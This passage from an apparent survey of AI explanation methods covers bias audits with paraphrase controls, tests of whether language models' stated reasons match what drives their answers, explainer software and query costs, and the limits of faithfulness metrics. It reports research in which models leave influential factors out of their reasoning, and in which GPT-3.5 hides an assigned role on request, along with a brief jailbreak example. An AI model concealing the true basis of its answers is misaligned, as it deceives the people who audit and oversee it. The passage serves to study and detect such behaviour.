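An edit meant to change one property of a text also changes its wording. In *Compared to What?*, Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026) swapped the patient's gender in 919 medical exam questions, and DeepSeek-R1 changed its answer to 14.9% of them. When they only reworded one sentence, it changed its answer to 14.1%. Without this comparison, the gender result would have looked like evidence of bias.

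They therefore compare each edit with a paraphrase that changes about the same share of the tokens, since paraphrases that change more tokens can flip more answers. On one question about whether patients could manage at home, paraphrases that changed 5% of the tokens flipped 6% of a small Llama model's answers, and those that changed 60% flipped 14%.

Gourabathina and colleagues concluded from MedPerturb, a set of altered patient descriptions, that gender and writing style influence models' medical advice. Yang and colleagues repeated the analysis with two Llama models and 100 descriptions. The edits had a larger effect than paraphrasing in only 5 of 120 tests, all involving the smaller model and a style full of exclamations and words such as "very". Controlling for sampling noise alone would not have been enough. The effect exceeded the variation between repeated runs in 14 of 24 combinations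 of edit, question and model, but in 12 of those 14 it did not exceed the effect of paraphrasing.

The method can detect strong effects. When the question was "Is this patient male?", swapping the gender flipped 87% of the smaller model's answers, and every measure showed the effect. But 100 descriptions are too few to detect small effects, and paraphrases that accidentally change the meaning make them even harder to detect. Yang and colleagues therefore interpret their null results as "no different from rewording", not as proof that gender has no influence.

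A flip rate also ignores which way the answers change. In another experiment, Qwen3-32B judged whether short biographies described professors or nurses. Swapping the person's gender, in either direction, changed the answer only 0.7 percentage points more often than rewording did. But changing a man to a woman lowered the log-odds of "professor" by about 0.5 on average. McNemar's test also takes direction into account, by checking whether answers flip more often one way than the other. Random flips from rewording should be equally common in both directions and cancel out, which helps explain how Arcuschin and colleagues could detect shifts of a few points.

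Neither control helps if the edit adds or removes real information. When Arcuschin and colleagues' system tried to test résumé length, the shortened versions lost achievements and occasionally whole jobs. Preferring the longer versions could then be reasonable, and the judge model rejected the test. Spanish fluency, which raised QwQ-32B's hiring rate by 4 points, is harder to interpret because it is both a skill and a hint of ethnicity. On four other models, Spanish raised the rate by 3.5 to 5 points, while French and German had little effect. This suggests that ethnicity explains part of the effect, but each comparison used only 200 résumés and none was statistically significant after correction for multiple tests.

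### Checking a model's stated reasons

Paired inputs can also test a model's explanation of its own decision. The auditor alters a factor, checks whether the answer changes, and compares the result with the model's explanation.

| | Model cites the factor | Model doesn't cite it |
|---|---|---|
| Answer moves | The stated reason has support | The factor is an unmentioned influence |
| Answer stays the same | The reason may be irrelevant, or the edit too weak | No sign of influence |

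Models can cite a factor that influences their decisions in one task and rarely mention it in another. In Arcuschin and colleagues' tests, flawless English raised acceptance in hiring by 21.5 points, and the models cited it in 79% of their reasoning. In loan decisions, it raised Gemma 3 12B's approval rate by 3.5 points, but the model cited it in 1% of the cases where the decision flipped.

Models can also leave out a reason on request. Arcuschin and colleagues had GPT-3.5 answer political questions as a Republican. This raised its rate of agreement by 19 points, and it mentioned the role in 18% of its reasoning. When they told it to hide the role, the shift was 23 points and it never mentioned the role.

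It is hard to define what counts as mentioning a factor. Under Arcuschin and colleagues' definition, reasoning that dismisses ethnicity as "not a factor" still mentions it. Their system therefore drops cases in which a factor affects a model's decisions but is dismissed in its reasoning, although an auditor would probably most want to see those cases.

Another test changes the model's written reasoning instead of the input. The researcher puts a mistake into one step, gives the edited reasoning back to the model and checks whether the answer changes. If it doesn't, the model may not be relying on what it wrote, or the mistake may be irrelevant to the question. For example, calling bacon a vegetable is a large change in meaning, but it gives the model no reason to change an answer that doesn't depend on what bacon is.

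*Enhancing Assessment of Self-Consistency in LLM Explanations using Perturbation Strength* (Le, Kurniawan and Lau, 2026) measures the strength of an edit on a scale from 0 (doesn't affect the argument) to 3 (clearly supports a different answer option). Gemini 3 Flash assigned the ratings, which correlated at 0.89 with a human annotator's. The distance between text embeddings, a common measure of how much a text has changed, had almost no correlation with the human ratings.

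They then rated the edits in an existing collection of tests. More than half scored 0 or 1, and for most of the models that had written the reasoning, fewer than 10% scored 3. Earlier results from these edits may therefore understate how much models depend on their reasoning.

Le and colleagues tested four small models, the largest with 8 billion parameters. On science questions, strong edits to the question changed Llama 3 8B's answer 84% of the time, compared with 29% for strong edits to its reasoning. The 29% figure is based on few cases, and the model may sometimes have detected the planted mistake and disregarded it. Edits to the question that should have made no difference often changed more than 20% of the models' answers, which is consistent with Yang and colleagues' results with paraphrases. Because the effects depend so much on the kind of edit, Le and colleagues recommend comparing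 models only under the same kind.

They also warn that a model can pass these tests even when its explanation doesn't match the internal process that produced its answers.

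## What the tools cost and save developers

Explaining a model from the outside can spare developers the need for access to its internals, new code whenever they change models, and specialist labour. Developers get all three savings with a small model that scores tabular data. With language models, each saving is smaller than the term "model-agnostic" implies, and querying the model can become the largest expense.

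### Access

Software for a method that needs only inputs and outputs may still require the whole model. For example, the LLMAttribution class in Captum, a library for neural networks built with PyTorch, applies LIME, Kernel SHAP and other perturbation methods to generated text. None of these methods requires weights in principle, but Captum's *LLM Attribution Classes* specifies a model that follows the conventions of Hugging Face, the main repository of downloadable models. According to a comment in an earlier version of Captum's source code, a wrapper won't work because the class calls the model's own functions for running and generating. A developer therefore can't pass it a function that sends prompts to a chatbot. The class also scores answers only by probability or log-probability, which rules out services that return only text.

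*Interpreto* (Poché, Mullor and colleagues, 2025) is a newer library with a similar restriction. It offers LIME, Kernel SHAP, occlusion and Sobol indices, but only for Hugging Face models.

ICX360 does more for developers who see only a model's text output, since both MExGen and CELL can work from text alone. However, Wei and colleagues describe connections only to Hugging Face models and to models served through an OpenAI-format interface by vLLM, a program for running downloadable models. A commercial service that uses the same format may also work, but a developer should test it before relying on the tick for "API access" in the paper's comparison table.

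That table needs some care because ICX360's own developers chose the columns. ICX360 gets all five ticks, and no other tool gets more than two. The table marks Captum as unable to explain a full answer, but according to both the paper's text and Captum's documentation, Captum can compute the log-probability of the entire output. Poché and colleagues also publish a comparison, with different columns, in which Interpreto gets five out of five.

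| Package | Models it works with | What it explains | Releases |
|---|---|---|---|
| SHAP | Any function that returns numbers | Class scores, or each generated token | 0.52.0 in May 2026 |
| LIME | Any function that returns numbers | Class probabilities or numerical predictions | None from mid-2020 to mid-2025 |
| Captum | PyTorch models; Hugging Face-style models for LLMAttribution | Class scores, whole answers, or each token with some methods | 0.9.0 in April 2026 |
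| ICX360 | Hugging Face models and models served with vLLM | Phrases or whole answers | Introduced in 2025 |
| Interpreto | Hugging Face models | Class scores, or chosen output tokens | Introduced in 2025 |
| shapiq | Any function that returns numbers | Shapley values and interactions | 1.8.0 in October 2026 |

SHAP is in active development. SHAP's *Release notes* (2026) date version 0.52.0 to 28 May, and a release candidate for 0.53.0 has since removed two dependencies, Numba and llvmlite. Captum is updated less often, and piwheels' *captum* page shows gaps of more than a year between its last three versions. LIME's original package has been much less active, but Captum, Interpreto and MExGen also implement the method, so developers can use LIME without depending on the old code.

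Cloud platforms also sell hosted versions. Amazon's SageMaker Clarify, launched in 2020, runs a form of Kernel SHAP on models that customers host with Amazon. Customers don't have to set up the queries themselves, but they still pay for the computing time the queries use.

### Changing the model

A developer using a black-box explainer can replace the model by passing in a different function. Supporting new models takes more work with shapiq's fast explainer for decision trees, which reads the trees directly, so its developers have to write a converter for each library that builds trees. Version 1.7.0 of shapiq, from August 2026, added converters for scikit-learn's boosted trees and fixed several errors in existing converters.

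One of those errors came from rounding. XGBoost, a library for boosted trees, rounds each input value to a lower precision before comparing it with the threshold at a split. shapiq didn't, so a value very close to a threshold could take a different branch in the explanation than in the model. The developers tested one type of XGBoost model and found that about half of the inputs took a different path in at least one tree. A black-box explainer can't make this mistake, because it runs the model itself to get each output.

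A tool can also introduce errors. Before version 1.8.0, shapiq's marginal replacement computed the baseline score from the whole dataset but the scores of partly masked inputs from a sample of it, so it compared scores based on different data.

When a developer switches models, the code may still work, but the existing explanations describe the old model, so the developer has to run all the queries again. Some settings, such as MExGen's splitting threshold and the choice of mask token, also need to be rechecked.

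### Specialist labour

Running these packages takes little expertise. In Interpreto, a user loads a model, creates an explainer, passes in a text and plots the result in about a dozen lines of code. Choosing the baseline, the units and the output score is harder, and users who don't choose get the defaults. By default, Interpreto scores whole words and uses logits. SHAP and shapiq may use only a sample of the background data that the user supplies, and in 2026 both began notifying users when they do.

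Mistakes can also be hard to notice. Until October 2026, shapiq's tree explainer had a bug that, for certain two-class models, gave users who asked about class 0 the explanation for class 1 without warning. In a loan model with "reject" as class 0, this would have reversed every sign, so a low income would have seemed to count against rejection. Someone who knows lending would probably have spotted the error, but a user familiar only with the software might have missed it.

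Poché and colleagues describe a debugging scenario in which attributions don't help. A developer uses Kernel SHAP on a model that recognises emotions in text. The highlighted words look sensible, yet some predictions are wrong. The developer then uses Interpreto's other half, which looks for recurring patterns in the model's activations, and finds that "fear" and "sadness" are poorly separated because two data sources numbered the emotions differently. However, a simple table of predicted against true emotions would probably have pointed to the same problem without any explanation software.

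Upgrading the tools also takes work. Version 1.8.0 of shapiq removed its functions for loading example datasets, and Captum Insights is no longer supported after version 0.8.0, according to Captum's *Model Interpretability for PyTorch*. A company that may have to reproduce an explanation years later should store the package version along with the settings.

### The price of one explanation

Suppose a developer wants to know which sentences in a prompt of 128 sentences and 5,000 tokens led to an answer, alone or in combination. The smallest number of queries that Butler and colleagues tested for ProxySPEX is 2n log₂ n for n features, which is 2 × 128 × 7 = 1,792 here. If every query has 5,000 tokens, the model processes about 9 million tokens to explain one answer.

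Prices vary widely between models, so the table assumes a round $1 per million input tokens. At $5 per million, every figure is five times as high.

| Method | Queries | Input tokens | Price |
|---|---|---|---|
| ContextCite | 32 | 160,000 | $0.16 |
| Removing one sentence at a time | 129 | 645,000 | $0.65 |
| ProxySPEX, smallest budget tested | 1,792 | 9.0 million | $8.96 |
| ProxySPEX, largest budget tested | 7,168 | 35.8 million | $35.84 |
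| SPEX | 26,880 | 134.4 million | $134.40 |

Butler and colleagues used the largest of these ProxySPEX budgets to test whether the method identifies the most influential features, so $8.96 may be too little to identify them.

Whatever the rate, 1,792 queries cost 1,792 times as much as reading the prompt once. Nine dollars is cheap for explaining a disputed medical or legal answer, but if a chatbot gives 1,000 such answers a day, explaining all of them would cost almost $9,000 a day.

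These prices assume that the service can report the probability of the original answer. If it returns only text, the model has to write a new answer for every masked prompt, which adds $1.79 for 200-token answers at $5 per million output tokens. Drawing 20 answers per prompt to average out chance differences raises the extra cost to $35.84 if the service charges for each prompt's input once. If it charges for the input all 20 times, the input alone costs $179.

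### Making it cheaper

Several changes reduce the bill, by very different amounts.

Random masks remove about half of the sentences, so deleting the masked sentences instead of replacing them with equally long filler shortens the average query by almost half. This lowers the price from $8.96 to about $4.50. The attributions may also change, because the model receives different text.

Some providers offer batch pricing, which charges less for large jobs that can wait, and a 50% discount would halve any price in the table. On a developer's own hardware, batching means running many inputs at once, which saves time but doesn't reduce the number of queries. shapiq 1.8.0 added this kind of batching for tabular data. By default, each evaluation of a feature set averages the model's output over 100 background rows, which the package now sends to the model together instead of one by one. The user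 sets the budget in evaluations, so a budget of 256 can still mean 25,600 queries.

Caching stores the results of earlier computation for reuse, which greatly reduces processing within a single query. Captum's LLMAttribution by default scores an answer one token at a time, and without a cache it would process the whole prompt again for each token. For a 25-token answer and 1,792 masks, it would process about 224 million tokens instead of 9 million. Captum can also score the whole answer in a single pass, though the scores may differ slightly.

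Caching across queries helps much less with random masks than with removing one sentence at a time, because a language model can reuse stored work only up to the first place where two prompts differ. Removing one sentence leaves the text before it unchanged, so about half of the reading is reusable. Among 1,792 random masks of 128 sentences, a new mask matches the opening of an earlier one for about ten sentences on average, so the cache saves about 8% of the reading.

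Coarser units save the most. If the software first groups the 128 sentences into 16 paragraphs of eight, the same formula gives 2 × 16 × 4 = 128 queries. It can then split the three most influential paragraphs into their 24 sentences and keep the other 13 whole. These 37 units need another 386 queries, which brings the total to 514, or $2.57. Deletion and a half-price batch cut that to about 65 cents. As with MExGen, the second round can't identify an influential sentence if the first round missed its paragraph.

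A smaller proxy model, as in Focus-LIME, saves little here. If a model at a tenth of the price handles the first round, the total falls only from $2.57 to about $1.99, because most of the queries come in the second round. A proxy saves more when the document is so long that narrowing it down accounts for most of the cost.

### Gradient methods

For developers who have the model's weights, gradients often take less computation. Token Highlighter needs only one gradient computation per prompt. This means running the network forwards once and then working backwards through it, which takes roughly twice as much computation as the forward run. The whole explanation therefore takes about as much computation as three queries, or about 1/600 of the ProxySPEX example.

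Some gradient methods take more computation than this. Poché and colleagues report that an attribution typically takes 5 to 20 gradient computations with a gradient method, or 10 to 100 runs of the model with a perturbation method. If each gradient counts as three runs, the ranges are 15 to 60 and 10 to 100, so the two kinds of method take similar amounts of computation. Captum's gradient class also repeats the calculation for every token of the answer. Integrated gradients, a method that averages the gradient at a series of points between a baseline and the input, might use 50 points. For a 25-token answer, that is 1,250 gradients, or about 3,750 runs, twice the ProxySPEX budget.

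The large savings therefore come from asking for less. Token Highlighter gives one score per token and no interactions.

### Mechanistic work

Mechanistic interpretability, by contrast, requires most of its computing in advance. A common first step is to train sparse autoencoders, networks that break a model's activations down into many features that people can try to label. These features are patterns inside the model, not parts of the input. According to Poché and colleagues, finding patterns in the activations from a modest set of texts takes minutes on a consumer graphics card, while training large sparse autoencoders can take hours.

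Complete suites of sparse autoencoders take far more computation. Google DeepMind's Gemma Scope, released in 2024, contains more than 400 sparse autoencoders for the Gemma 2 models. The company reported that building the suite took about 15% of the computation used to train the 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2, which learned from 8 trillion tokens. Training takes about three times as much computation per token as running a model, so building the suite took as much as running the same model on 3.6 trillion tokens. At 9 million tokens per explanation, that is enough for about 400,000 ProxySPEX explanations.

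Training such a suite is not worthwhile for a developer who needs only ten explanations. But once someone has trained and published one, using it on a new prompt takes little more than a single run of the model. Outside testing needs 1,792 queries for every answer, so it can use more compute per output even though it requires almost no setup.

Labour also changes the comparison. Attribution graphs are diagrams of how features inside a model lead from a prompt to an output. In March 2025, Anthropic's researchers estimated that understanding the circuits they saw took a few hours of human effort, even for prompts of only tens of words, and that the method gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they had tried. If every prompt takes three hours, including the failures, each useful explanation takes 12 hours of a specialist's time, which costs far more than the queries in any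 row of the price table. Language models now write many of the feature labels, which reduces the labour, but someone still has to check them.

### Models that predict the result

Developers might be able to skip most queries by training a model to predict the results. Li, Guo and colleagues (2026) tried this with multiple-choice questions in *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*. They added a line such as "Hint: A" to each question and recorded how Qwen3-8B, a small language model, answered with and without it. They chose the prompts so that the hint changed the answer about half the time. They then trained a copy of Qwen3-8B to predict whether removing the hint would change the answer, and what the new answer would be.

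| Model making the prediction | Both parts correct |
|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, trained | 83.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, trained | 58.1% |
| Qwen3-8B, untrained | 8.9% |

The untrained model predicted a change in only 8.6% of cases, so it greatly underestimated its dependence on hints. Training corrected most of this error, and it worked much better when the model learned to predict its own behavior than when another model of similar size learned to predict that behavior.

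Li and colleagues attribute the gap to privileged access, meaning that a model can use its own internals in ways an outsider can't. A simpler explanation for this task is that the trained copy can still approximate how Qwen3-8B would answer the question without a hint, which is most of what it has to predict. The researchers note that the task resembles earlier work on whether models can predict their own outputs. Their other experiments, in which models describe features inside a network, are better evidence for access to internals.

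The method has not been shown to save money. Testing one hint directly takes two queries and gives the true result, while the predictor takes one query and is wrong about one time in six. Training the predictor also requires access to the weights and a set of examples, each of which takes queries to produce. A predictor could save money on long prompts, where it might replace hundreds of queries, but the experiment covered only a single hint in a fixed format. Li and colleagues recommend checking such self-descriptions with more rigorous methods when the stakes are high.

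Some of the investment may carry over to a closely related model. In the experiments on internal features, an explainer built from Llama 3 8B described the features of Llama 3.1 8B just as well as one built from Llama 3.1 8B itself. One built from Qwen3-8B did worse, scoring less than half as high on raw activations.

### Debugging and vendor assessment

Outside testing is worthwhile for developers who already have an odd result and want a clue to its cause. LIME's newsgroup example is a typical success because a developer could confirm the fault by deleting the headers and measuring accuracy again. ICX360 includes a tutorial on jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around a model's safety training. In its example, Token Highlighter gives the highest score to the sentence that asks how to cause physical harm, not to the role-play around it. Token Highlighter needs white-box access,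 so it suits a company examining its own model.

A buyer with only black-box access to a vendor's model often cares more about general behaviour than about single answers. This makes the queries easier to afford, because the result applies to every applicant until the vendor changes the model. In the bias tests by Arcuschin and colleagues, testing one property took up to 5,000 queries. At the prices used above, 5,000 queries with 1,000 input tokens and 500 output tokens each would cost $17.50. A buyer can reduce the cost of later tests by negotiating for output probabilities and for notice of each new version.

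### Explanations required by law

The law requires companies to explain some decisions, whether or not they can see inside the models they use. In the United States, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act entitles people who are refused credit to the specific reasons. The official commentary on Regulation B, which implements the Act, accepts more than one way of choosing those reasons. For example, a lender that uses a scoring system may pick the factors on which the applicant scored furthest below the average for all applicants, or furthest below the average for applicants who only just passed.

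The reasons for refusing an applicant can depend on the baseline used for comparison. Suppose an applicant earns more than the average applicant but less than those who narrowly passed, and the scorer gives more points for higher incomes. Income can be a reason for refusal if the baseline is the applicants who narrowly passed, but not if it is the average applicant. Attribution software can use either baseline if the lender supplies the right background data, but its default may match neither.

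European law is more open to counterfactuals. The EU's data protection regulation entitles people to meaningful information about the logic of certain automated decisions. In February 2025, the EU's Court of Justice applied this rule to the case of an Austrian customer whom a mobile phone company had turned down after an automated credit check. The court ruled that a complex formula isn't enough and that the explanation must describe the procedure and principles actually applied to the person's data. It suggested that it could be enough to tell the customer how far different personal data would have changed the result, which is the kind of statement a counterfactual search produces.

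The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, also gives people a right to an explanation of certain decisions that rely on high-risk systems. The explanation must cover the system's role in the decision and the decision's main elements. Software that only queries the model can help explain the main elements, but it can't show how the model's output was used, such as whether a loan officer followed or overruled a score.

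## How far the scores can be trusted

A tool returns a score for every feature, whether or not the scores are reliable. Developers usually check them by measuring faithfulness, which is how well an explanation predicts what the model does when its input changes. Every such check has its own assumptions. Two mathematical results also limit what a user can learn even from a perfectly calculated score.

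### Deletion and insertion curves

A deletion test removes features in order of their scores, highest first, and records the output after each removal. If the scores are good, the output falls quickly. An insertion test starts with every feature removed and puts the features back in the same order, so the output should rise quickly. Møller, Ibragimov and Igel (2026), in *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness*, write the insertion score for d features as

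(1/d) Σ c(i), summed from i = 1 to d

where c(i) measures how close the output with only the top i features comes to the original output. For the loan scorer, the score itself can serve as c:

| Order | Scores as features are removed | Mean | Scores as features are added | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income, debt record, postcode | 30, 20, 20 | 23.3 | 50, 80, 92 | 74 |
| Income, postcode, debt record | 30, 30, 20 | 26.7 | 50, 62, 92 | 68 |
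| Postcode, debt record, income | 80, 50, 20 | 50 | 20, 30, 92 | 47.3 |

The first order, which is also the order of the Shapley values, has the lowest deletion mean and the highest insertion mean. But the curves test only the order, so attributions of 90, 2 and 1 would score exactly as well as the Shapley values of 46, 20 and 6.

The test also assumes that a single order can be right for any number of features. Møller and colleagues prove that the order with the best curve gives the best set of every size, as long as each best set contains the next smaller one. That condition can fail. For example, if one feature is worth 10 points alone, and two others are worth 50 points together but nothing separately, the best single feature isn't in the best pair.

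A bigger problem is that the result depends on what replaces the removed features. In *Back to the Baseline*, Picard, Boissin and colleagues (2025) ran deletion tests on more than 15 attribution methods with over 2,000 photographs, and the ranking of the methods changed with the replacement. They prove that this happens even with linear models. For example, if f = 3x1 + x2, with x1 = 1 and x2 = 10, setting x1 to zero changes the output by 3 and setting x2 to zero changes it by 10, so x2 should rank as the more important feature. Adding random noise with a mean of 0.5 instead changes the output by an average of 1.5 for x1 and 0.5 for x2, so x1 should rank first.

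Insertion rankings changed much less across 11 replacements, but 80% of the insertion score came from images unlike anything the model normally receives. Picard and colleagues conclude that insertion favours whichever method returns the image to normal in the fewest steps.

### Predicting the output on new masks

A stricter test also checks the size of the scores. The researcher removes random sets of features, adds up their attributions and compares the sum with the fall in the output. Kang and colleagues tested SPEX in a similar way. *Do Feature Attributions Need Generative Flows?* (2026) reports the correlation between the sum and the fall over 100 random subsets, each containing about 5% of an image's values. Infidelity, another common measure, is the average squared difference between the sum and the fall.

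These two measures can give very different impressions. The table applies the loan scorer's Shapley values to the six masks that remove some but not all features.

| Removed | I | D | P | I and D | I and P | D and P |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predicted fall | 46 | 20 | 6 | 66 | 52 | 26 |
| Actual fall | 62 | 30 | 12 | 72 | 62 | 42 |

The correlation is 0.98, yet the Shapley values underestimate every fall, typically by about 11 points.

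A surrogate fitted to these six masks does better on the test because it is tested on the same masks it was fitted to. Least squares gives attributions of 52.4, 26.4 and 12.4, which cut the typical error to about 5 points. But they add up to 91.2, so the surrogate predicts a score of 0.8 for an application with everything removed, while the real score is 20.

Drawing new masks of the same kind prevents the surrogate from memorising the answers, but the test is still partly circular. Sarpong and Commey explain that the attribution with the lowest infidelity for a given kind of perturbation is a least-squares fit to perturbations of that kind. A test that draws masks the way LIME does will therefore favour LIME. *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (2026) similarly argues that, for language models, a method that scores features by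 zeroing them should in theory be unbeatable on a deletion test that measures the change in probability, because both measure the same thing.

The choice of replacement causes the same problem. If both the tool and the test paint removed patches grey, and the model reacts oddly to grey, the scores will describe that reaction and still pass the test. *Beyond Output Faithfulness* (2025) notes that insertion and deletion measure sensitivity only along the sequence of altered images that the researcher tests. A good result still shows that a handful of numbers can summarise many queries. To get evidence that the scores hold more widely, the researcher has to test them with a different replacement, as Basu and Chakraborty did with deletion and random words.

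Some methods are optimized directly for the measures used to evaluate them. Møller and colleagues train a network to draw heat maps with good insertion curves, so its insertion score is not independent evidence of the maps' quality. The training doesn't seem to have spoiled the maps, since the method also does well on other measures, including stability. The survey *Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)* (2025) describes a more worrying case, Fake-CAM, a deliberately wrong attribution that outscored leading methods on existing faithfulness measures.

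### Repeating, retraining and planting

The easiest check is to run the tool again. *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations* (2026) grouped people's ages into bands, kept the classifier the same, and measured how much the attribution for age changed. The change exceeded the tool's run-to-run noise in all six conditions with KernelSHAP, but in only two with LIME, which was 2.5 to 4.6 times less consistent across repeats. A difference between one LIME explanation from before the banding and one from after would therefore often have been noise.

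Consistency is necessary, but it is easy to achieve without being right. A tool that gives every feature the same score is perfectly stable.

Another check replaces the model's weights with random numbers. The explanation should then change, but it hardly did for some gradient methods, such as guided backpropagation. Tools that only query the model should pass easily because random weights change its outputs, so passing is only weak evidence that their scores can be trusted.

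Retraining avoids unrealistic inputs. In a test called ROAR (remove and retrain), researchers remove the top-ranked features from the training data, train a new model and check whether accuracy falls further than it does when they remove features at random. The result describes the new model rather than the original, as with the forest that predicted bicycle rentals.

In the most convincing tests, researchers plant a feature whose influence is known. Sarpong and Commey describe a procedure by Bastings and colleagues for text classifiers. The researchers add a shortcut to the training data, such as a word that gives away the label, and confirm that the trained model uses it. Then they check whether the explanation ranks that word near the top. Passages that people mark as important can't provide a known right answer in this way, because the model may have relied on something else. The method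 assumes that real faults resemble planted ones, but a single word with a strong effect is easier to detect than, say, a mild preference for formal language throughout an application.

The tests also give conflicting results. Sarpong and Commey cite work by Tomsett and colleagues in which the method that ranked first on one faithfulness measure often ranked last on another. They recommend using several measures and reporting where they conflict.

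### What a score reveals about a small change

Even if the scores pass every test, a loan applicant may not be able to tell from the sign of the income attribution whether a slightly higher income would help.

Take a model with one feature, f(x) = x, and a baseline that is 0 or 10 with equal probability. At x = 5 the output is 5 and the average baseline output is also 5, so the Shapley value is 0. Yet the slope is 1, and any increase in x raises the output. Two other models get the same attribution at the same point:

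| Model | Output at 5 | Average output at 0 and 10 | Attribution | Slope at 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| f(x) = x | 5 | 5 | 0 | 1 |
| f(x) = 5 | 5 | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| f(x) = 10 − x | 5 | 5 | 0 | −1 |

Someone who sees only the attribution can't tell whether the output would rise, fall or stay the same.

In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (2022), Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues prove that this problem is general. Their theorem covers every attribution method that is both complete and linear, including SHAP and integrated gradients. A method is complete if its attributions sum to the output minus the average baseline output, a property also called the efficiency axiom. It is linear, in their sense, if it treats a model that is a sum of one-feature functions as a set of separate models, one for each function.

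The proof works by changing the model's outputs away from the input being explained. Suppose f(x) = x up to x = 6 and then falls steadily to 4 at x = 10. Nothing has changed near x = 5, but the average baseline output is now (0 + 4)/2 = 2, so the attribution rises from 0 to 3. Other changes away from x = 5 could produce any attribution. For any local behaviour and any attribution, a sufficiently flexible class of models therefore contains a model that has both.

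Now suppose a user tries to decide from the attribution whether a model has one local behaviour or another, such as responding to a feature or ignoring it. Sensitivity is the chance of recognising a model that responds, and specificity is the chance of recognising one that doesn't, both in the worst case. The theorem states that

specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

Tossing a coin gives 0.5 for each, which already reaches the limit.

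The theorem assumes that the feature varies continuously around the input and that some of the baseline lies outside the small range in question. It also assumes that the class of models can bend as in the example, which ordinary neural networks can. Linear models can't, so SHAP is reliable for them once the user allows for the position of the baseline. Gradients are also reliable if the change is small enough.

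A worst-case result leaves open how often trained models actually behave this way, so Bilodeau and colleagues ran experiments on eight public datasets, five of them tabular and three made up of small images. They trained ten neural networks on each dataset and explained 20 inputs. To get the true answers, they moved one feature at a time by up to 10% of its range in either direction and recorded the outputs. They then asked whether the attributions could answer two questions:

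- Would raising the feature increase the output more than lowering it?
- Does the output respond unusually strongly to the feature?

SHAP and integrated gradients performed close to guessing in almost every case. LIME and two gradient methods did much better on some of the tabular tasks, which is consistent with their focus on inputs near the one being explained. On images, every method was close to guessing. The image test was harsh because it tested individual pixels while the SHAP software removed pixels in blocks, so it doesn't show that SHAP fails to find an important region of a picture.

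The remedy is to put the question to the model. To find out whether a feature matters within a certain range, the software queries the model at n random points in that range and looks for any change. If the output can't change faster than L per unit of the feature, a change of size ε has to spread over a stretch of inputs about 2ε/L wide. In a range of width δ, the chance of hitting it at least once is

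1 − (1 − 2ε/(Lδ))ⁿ

With L = 1, δ = 0.05 and ε = 0.01, the test finds the change 92% of the time using five queries, and it never reports a change that isn't there. The number of queries needed rises steeply when several features can change together. For ten features, Bilodeau and colleagues estimate that a success rate above 90% takes roughly 20,000 queries. But many practical questions are narrower. For example, an applicant who wants to know the effect of earning $5,000 more needs one extra query.

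The theorem limits what users can infer from exact Shapley values, which satisfy both completeness and linearity. Later papers have misreported it. *The Attribution Impossibility* (Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads, 2026) describes it as proof that the two properties can't coexist, and Sarpong and Commey give a similar account.

### When retraining reverses the ranking

Caraker and colleagues prove a different impossibility, about rankings of features across a whole dataset. They want a ranking to have three properties:

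- Faithful: if a model's importance score is higher for one feature than for another, the ranking agrees.
- Stable: the ranking is the same for every model that the training procedure might produce.
- Complete: the ranking puts every pair of features in order, with no ties. This has nothing to do with completeness in Bilodeau and colleagues' theorem.

The proof takes four lines. Suppose income and debt-to-income ratio are so closely related that one training run produces a model that relies more on income, and another produces one that relies more on the ratio. A complete ranking has to put one of them first, say income. A stable ranking keeps income first for both models, so it is unfaithful to the second.

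The key assumption is that training can produce both kinds of model. Caraker and colleagues show that it will if the features are correlated and interchangeable, and if training is partly random and doesn't favour either feature. The problem disappears without the randomness; when they switched off random sampling in XGBoost, all 50 training runs gave the same ranking. The problem also disappears when one correlated feature is clearly more important than the other. In loan data from Lending Club, none of the three correlated pairs they found was unstable. It is unclear how large the difference must be, because the paper reports a reversal rate of 48% in one experiment and zero in another for the same correlation (0.9) and the same difference between two coefficients.

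Such reversals are common in practice. In a dataset of breast tumour measurements, the largest perimeter and the largest area have a correlation of 0.98, yet their order differed in 48% of pairs of training runs. Caraker and colleagues also trained 20 models on each of 77 public datasets. In 68% of the datasets, at least one correlated pair changed order in more than 10% of the models. Datasets with many features meet this criterion more easily because they contain more pairs, and the figure was 93% among those with 20 or more features.

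The tool's own randomness explains little of this. In 20 runs of KernelSHAP on a single neural network, 11% of feature pairs were unstable, compared with 87% across 20 retrained networks.

In a simulation with five correlated kinds of income, 43% of 6,602 rejected applicants would have received a different main reason for refusal depending on which of 25 equally trained models the lender used.

Caraker and colleagues overstate the result when they call audits of this kind a coin flip. A lender deploys one model, and a ranking for that model can be faithful and complete. Stability across retraining matters when someone makes a claim about the training procedure or the world, such as "income is the main driver of default", or expects the reasons to stay the same after an update.

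The paper's solution, DASH, averages the importance scores over many retrained models and reports near-equal features as tied instead of ranking every pair. On simulated data, averaging 25 models cut reversals to below 1%. On the tumour data, the perimeter and area still swapped places 30% of the time with 25 models. The paper reports no reversals with 50, but the experiment only had 50 models, so there was probably only one such average to examine. DASH also requires retraining the model, which a customer with black-box access can't do.

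### When two tools disagree

Different tools often rank features differently for the same prediction. The best-known study of this, by Krishna and colleagues in 2022, compared six attribution methods on four tasks. According to Sarpong and Commey, the median rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5, where 1 is complete agreement. *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (2026) separates this from a second kind of disagreement, which arises when one explanation method is applied to different models that make the same predictions.

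Much of the disagreement between tools is to be expected, because they answer different questions, as with the loan applicant's two figures for income, 62 and 46. Sarpong and Commey therefore suggest some checks before anyone treats a disagreement as a finding:

1. Confirm that both tools explain the same output score and use the same features.
2. Compare their baselines and their ways of removing features.
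3. Run each tool again with a much larger budget to see how much of the gap is estimation error.

If the tools still disagree after that, the disagreement is real. Choosing between them then means deciding which question matters.

Agreement between tools deserves some caution as well, because developers can build models that yield misleading explanations.

### Do explanations help people find faults?

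In an early test in their LIME paper, Ribeiro and colleagues deliberately trained a bad classifier that told wolves from huskies by the snow in the background. They showed ten of its predictions to 27 graduate students. At first, 10 students trusted the model and 12 mentioned snow as a possible cue. After seeing LIME's explanations, 3 trusted it and 25 mentioned snow. The explanations clearly helped, though the fault was easy to see once LIME had highlighted the snow.

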